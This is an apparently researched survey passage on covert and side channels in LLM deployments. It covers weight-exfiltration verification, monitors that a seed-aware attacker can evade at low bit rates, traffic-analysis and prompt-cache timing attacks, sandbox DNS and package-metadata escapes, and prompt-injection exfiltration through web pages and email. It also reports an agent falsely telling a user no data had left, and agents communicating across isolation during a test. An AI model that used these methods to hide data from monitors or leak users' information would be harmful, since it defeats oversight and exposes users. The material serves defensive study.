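*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to remove most of a server's control over which tokens it sends. A short number called a seed determines all the random numbers that a language model's software uses to pick tokens. One common method adds a random number to each token's score and picks the token with the highest total. Anyone with the model, the prompt and the seed can repeat the calculation and find which token the server should have sent.

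In this design, a trusted computer logs every prompt, answer and seed. A separate verification server recalculates randomly chosen answers, and the inference server cannot predict which ones. Because the verification server already has the full text, it can check all the tokens in one pass, which takes much less computing time than generating them one by one.

An honest server's output does not always match the verifier's recalculation. Graphics processors may add numbers in a different order each time, and the resulting rounding errors can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the server picks. Rinberg and colleagues therefore accept any token that such errors could plausibly have produced. If the verifier would accept *A* different tokens at some position, a thief can send at most log₂ *A* bits there without detection. For most positions, *A* is 1, so the thief can send no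 hidden bits there without detection.

In the experiments, about 2% of positions had more than one plausible token. If each of those positions offers two choices, the text can carry an average of about 0.02 bits per token, or 20 bits in an answer of 1,000 tokens. Unverified text of the same length can carry up to 500 bits, at half a bit per token. The 20-bit figure is approximate, and the theorem behind it assumes that the thief's receiver does not know the seed and that the server has little time to search for useful answers.

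For the model Qwen3-30B-A3B, Rinberg and colleagues calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the outgoing information, with a false-alarm rate below 1%. With a terabyte of weights and a terabyte of traffic a day, the theft would take more than 200 days instead of about one. They point out that a theft this slow may be worth little, because the model could be out of date before the thief has all of it.

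These limits apply only to the content of the answers. Rinberg and colleagues assume that the server has no side channels, so their proof does not cover a server that encodes data in the timing of its answers. The log and the verifier must also be trustworthy. The method checks only that the server ran the model honestly, so it cannot detect a leak by the model itself. If the model writes a confidential part of its prompt into an answer, the verifier's copy does the same and the two answers match. Label tracking covers this case if the labels are correct.

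### Combining weak evidence

A patient attacker can imitate the rounding errors of an honest server. Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, found that between 41% and 87% of honest answers contained at least one mismatch, depending on the model, so an alarm that sounds at the first mismatch would be useless. They also tried an alarm that sounds at the first token the 2025 method classed as dangerous. It missed the simpler of their two attacks and raised false alarms in nearly every long run of honest traffic.

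Their own method collects evidence over many answers. It first measures how often honest answers contain mismatches, and how close the competing tokens' scores were in each case. The monitor then keeps a running score that starts at 1. An answer with a more suspicious mismatch than expected can raise the score, and an answer without one can lower it. The monitor raises an alarm if the score reaches 200. If future honest traffic resembles the traffic used for calibration, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs.

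The monitor caught every simulated theft in which the attacker did not know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers. An attacker who knows the seed can do better by hiding bits only where two tokens are almost tied. The monitor caught this attack on Qwen3-32B at 0.026 bits per token. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, whose honest answers contain more mismatches, it missed the attack at 0.030 bits per token in a test of 250 answers.

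At 0.030 bits per token and about four bytes of text per token, a service that sends a terabyte of text a day would take around three years to leak a terabyte of weights. Leaking a 256-bit key would take only about 8,500 tokens. Honest answers in that experiment averaged about 280 tokens, so roughly 30 answers of that length would leak the key.

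## Deployed systems: observed leaks and reported incidents

The thefts in those tests were simulated, and researchers chose the data sent over the channels they measured on shared hardware. People have long asked whether anyone uses covert channels outside the laboratory.

### Whether anyone uses them

Millen described in 1999 how much an attacker would have to do to exploit a covert channel. Someone has to plant a Trojan, which must find the sensitive data, encode it and leak it over a long time. A cooperating program at a lower level of secrecy has to run at the same time to receive the data, and neither program may set off an alarm in the audit records. Researchers could demonstrate covert channels in experiments, but for many years nobody would say whether they occurred in the wild, because the subject was too sensitive. In a one-word answer at a workshop, Robert Morris, a former chief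 scientist of the US National Computer Security Center, finally said that they did.

Millen gives no further details, so Morris's answer shows only that somebody had tried, not who, how often or how successfully. Public reports have remained scarce, partly because a successful leak leaves little evidence. As with the shared disk, a complete log may contain only permitted operations. Attackers also tend to have easier options, such as sending files over the internet, and a program that can already do that has no reason to signal with file locks.

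Most public cases come from researchers who looked for a flaw, told the company and published after it had time to respond. Each case proves that some assumption about a real system was false. These cases don't show how common leaks are, because nobody knows how many systems researchers examined without finding anything, or how many attackers found the same flaw and kept quiet. For the same reasons, a system with no reported incidents may still leak.

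### Topics inferred from encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces while the model is still generating it. Encryption hides the text, but each encrypted piece is longer than the original by a fixed amount, so an eavesdropper can work out the length of each piece and see when it arrives. This is a side channel because the leak is accidental. According to Microsoft, the eavesdropper could be a government with access to an internet provider or someone connected to the same Wi-Fi router as the user.

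Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and colleagues, in *What Was Your Prompt?*, used the sizes of encrypted packets to work out the length of each token in an AI assistant's reply, then guessed the reply from those lengths. They found the leak at many companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Some companies responded by adding random padding to each packet, and others already sent several tokens at a time.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could pick out conversations on one sensitive topic. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each one 100 times to 28 commercial models. They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora, recorded the encrypted traffic, and trained classifiers to recognise the topic from packet sizes and timings. They then tested the classifiers on versions of the question not used in training.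 On a scale where 100% is perfect and guessing scores about 50%, the best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the models. The lowest score for any model was 71%.

Real eavesdroppers would face a harder problem, because few conversations are about any one topic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well an eavesdropper would do with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one about money laundering. For 17 models, they reported that an eavesdropper could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms.

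That estimate is less certain than it sounds. For four of these models, the share of alarms that are correct falls from 100% to 10.5% when the eavesdropper tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated questions, a fifth of the Quora set, would produce exactly this drop. The 100% figure therefore seems to mean that the classifier raised no false alarms in a sample of a few thousand. A classifier that wrongly flagged one unrelated conversation in 5,000 could easily get the same result. With 10,000 unrelated conversations for every target, it would raise about two false alarms for every 0.2 correct ones, so only 9% of its alarms would be right. McDonald and Bar Or also advise a conservative reading.

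They also tested three defences on versions of GPT-4o mini, a model on which the defences worked relatively poorly:

| Defence | Classifier's score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding random padding to each piece | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending five tokens at a time | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Inserting fake pieces at random times | 98.1% | 93.3% |

None of these defenses closes the channel, although McDonald and Bar Or think padding probably makes current attacks impractical. Their estimates give this some support. In their main experiment, which used earlier traffic than the padding test, the same Microsoft-hosted version of GPT-4o mini scored 93.4% without padding, close to the padded score in the table. At that level, only 2.3% of alarms would be correct if the eavesdropper tried to find a tenth of the target conversations. Inserting fake pieces typically doubles or triples the traffic.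 Sending more tokens at a time worked better on most other models, but it makes the reply appear in bursts.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying companies in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI introduced defences in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October, while some other companies declined to act or never replied. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reports no indication that anyone had used the attack, but this is weak reassurance because an eavesdropper who only records traffic leaves no sign for the company to find.

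Defences by the largest companies do not automatically protect the applications that other developers build on their models. *NetEcho* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) examined seven common ways of setting up such applications and found full defences in only one. In its attack, the attacker first uses the same application as the victim and records many conversations along with the traffic they produce. The attacker then finds the recordings whose traffic most resembles the victim's and has language models write a conversation that would fit. On medical and legal applications, this recovered about 70% of the information in a conversation on average. That figure measures similarity in meaning, so a reconstruction can score well and still get important details wrong.

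Padding also leaves the timing of the traffic visible. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a classifier could identify which of ten kinds of task a team of AI agents was working on. With all size information removed, the classifier was still right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The experiments used small models on the researchers' own servers, and the classifier was given the ten possible tasks in advance. The results are therefore better evidence for the general point about padding than for how well the attack would work against a commercial service.

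### Shared prompt caches

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's standard instructions. A company can store the results of processing that text and reuse them for the next prompt that begins the same way, so the first token of the reply arrives sooner. If customers share the stored results, one customer can guess how another's prompt began, send the guess and learn from the delay whether it was right. Two cooperating customers could use the same cache as a covert channel by agreeing on a text that one of them either sends or does not send.

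Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. To check whether customers shared cached prompts, they used one account to send a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then used another to send a prompt that began with the first 4,750 of those letters. They timed 250 requests of this second kind and 250 made entirely of new random letters. Without caching, both kinds should take equally long on average. They counted a difference as caching only if chance would produce one that large less than once in 100 million tests.

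Eight of the 17 providers cached prompts, and seven of those shared a cache among all customers for at least one model. OpenAI did so for an embedding model, which turns text into numbers for uses such as search, but its cache for GPT-4o mini was shared only within each customer's organisation. Gu and colleagues did not try to recover anyone's real prompts. They reported their findings to the providers in October 2024, and at least five made changes, such as no longer sharing caches between organisations or explaining their caching rules.

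Limiting a cache to one account protects customers from one another but doesn't protect people who share an account. Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Isonomy*, point out that resellers often put many users behind a single account, and that an attacker may have stolen a key or hijacked an agent that uses it. On their own test system, an attacker inside the victim's account picked the right prompt out of eight candidates 28% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Their defence keeps a shared cache but delays the first token until about when it would have arrived without the stored text. In one test, the system handled 98% as much work as with unprotected sharing.

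Delaying the reply may not be enough. *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026), by the same researchers, shows that common serving software passes the time saved on to every request waiting in the same queue. In one measurement, reusing 1,024 tokens for one request made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can therefore place its own short requests in the queue and time those instead. Under realistic traffic on one server at up to half its capacity, a single attempt almost always showed whether the server had stored a text of 256 tokens or more.

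Commercial services may be harder to attack this way. Sun and Xiao sent either a very long prompt or a short one to services from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with short requests just before and after it. The long prompt visibly delayed its own reply, but any effect on the surrounding requests was too small to distinguish from measurement noise. This result applies only to the timings and placements they tested. A different placement might put the attacker's requests in the same queue as the victim's.

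Sun and Xiao also proved a limit that applies to every design. If text stored for one customer gives another a faster reply, a lower bill or any other visible benefit, that benefit reveals that someone sent the text. A provider that allows no leaks must therefore keep all the savings. If it accepts a small leak ε, a customer's benefit from text written by *k* other accounts is at most roughly proportional to *k* × ε. They recommend separate caches for groups that do not trust one another, the same fixed division that Proctor and Neumann favoured.

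### Hidden routes out of a sandbox

ChatGPT can run code in a sandbox, an enclosed environment that OpenAI designed to have no direct internet access. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) describes a gap in this isolation that let programs in the sandbox look up the numerical address behind a domain name, even though they could not connect to an outside computer.

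Such a request passes along a chain of servers and can end at one that the domain's owner controls. The name in the request can therefore carry data out, and the reply can carry data back. This is a covert channel by Kemmerer's definition, because the lookup service is meant to find addresses, not hold messages. Attackers had already used lookups this way in the SolarWinds espionage campaign, which the security company FireEye exposed in December 2020. The malware encoded the name of each victim's network in its lookups.

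To demonstrate the flaw, Check Point Research built a customised version of ChatGPT that posed as a personal doctor. When a user uploaded laboratory results and described symptoms, ChatGPT gave an ordinary-looking medical assessment, while the patient's name and the assessment went to the researchers' server. ChatGPT normally asks for approval before it sends data to an outside service, but its safeguards treated the sandbox as unable to send anything, so the user saw no request. When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not.

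OpenAI had already found the underlying problem on its own and finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports no evidence that anyone exploited it maliciously. The safeguards for legitimate transfers relied on the sandbox being offline, but the sandbox blocked only ordinary connections and not lookups. The leak therefore did not involve a failure of those safeguards.

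Check Point Research's "The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox" (September 2026) described a second flaw, a classical storage channel. According to eSecurity Planet's *ChatGPT Flaw Let Attackers Secretly Hijack a Victim's AI Session* (2026), different customers' sandboxes all had access to the same internal service for software packages. One sandbox could write data into the packages' metadata, and another could read it there.

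In the demonstration, a hidden instruction made the victim's ChatGPT session collect emails from a connected Gmail account and send them to the attacker's ChatGPT account. The attacker did not need a server outside OpenAI's systems to receive them, so a check on outside addresses would not have stopped the transfer. OpenAI has since shut down the service involved. Kemmerer's matrix could have exposed this channel only if the analyst had included a row for the package records.

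Researchers staged both of these leaks, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an unstaged failure of isolation. METR, which evaluates AI models, found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents had communicated with one another during a cybersecurity test that was supposed to keep them apart.

### Ordinary requests that nobody had restricted

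Other leaks need no hidden channel, because an AI agent already has permission to contact the outside world. In 2025 the security company Radware demonstrated an attack called ShadowLeak. An email with hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to gather information from the user's inbox and send it to a server the attacker controlled. The user did not see this happen, even though the data left through an ordinary web request.

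*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured this kind of leak by recording network traffic instead of reading the agent's answers. The test agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small language model, and had a secret in its prompt. In every run, the user asked the agent to summarise a web page that contained instructions to send the secret to an outside server. The researchers varied where on the page the instructions appeared, whether the agent reached the page directly or through redirects, and whether it had to send the secret whole or in four parts.

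The agent contacted the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88%. In 95% of those runs its answer to the user looked harmless, so anyone who checked only the answers would have missed nearly all the leaks. In 120 further runs with harmless pages, the agent never contacted that server, so the traffic was a reliable sign that the instructions had worked.

Splitting the secret made the attack less reliable. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 99% of runs that sent the secret whole and 77% of runs that sent it in parts. It is less clear how well splitting avoids detection. Lan and colleagues report that some of the secret appeared in the first request in 26% of the split runs, but within the first three requests in only 16%. Under their definition, the second figure cannot be lower than the first, so at least one must be wrong.

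They then tried several defences on the simplest version of the attack, with 30 runs for each:

| Defence | Runs in which the agent contacted the attacker's server |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Instructions to ignore commands in web pages | 67% |
| Marks around web content to label it untrusted | 100% |
| Both of these | 57% |
| A list of permitted domains | 0% |

The list worked because ordinary software enforced it after the model had made its request, so the result did not depend on whether the model obeyed. Label tracking has the same advantage. No leaks occurred with either of two filters that inspected outgoing requests for secrets, but the evidence for them is harder to interpret. The share of runs in which the agent tried to leak fell from 100% to 23% with one filter and 0% with the other, although a filter that acts only after the model has made a request should not change how often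 the agent tries.

Lan and colleagues obtained the 88% figure by giving a single small model the secret directly, with almost no security instructions, so it does not estimate how often real agents leak. Commercial agents may resist such simple attacks more often, but real attackers can also write more persuasive instructions.

The perfect score for the list of permitted domains is similarly limited, because the attacker's server was obviously not on the list. Lan and colleagues note that an attacker could send data through a permitted site by taking control of part of it or using an open redirect there. They also tested only web requests, so their results do not cover a sandbox that blocks those requests but still allows name lookups.
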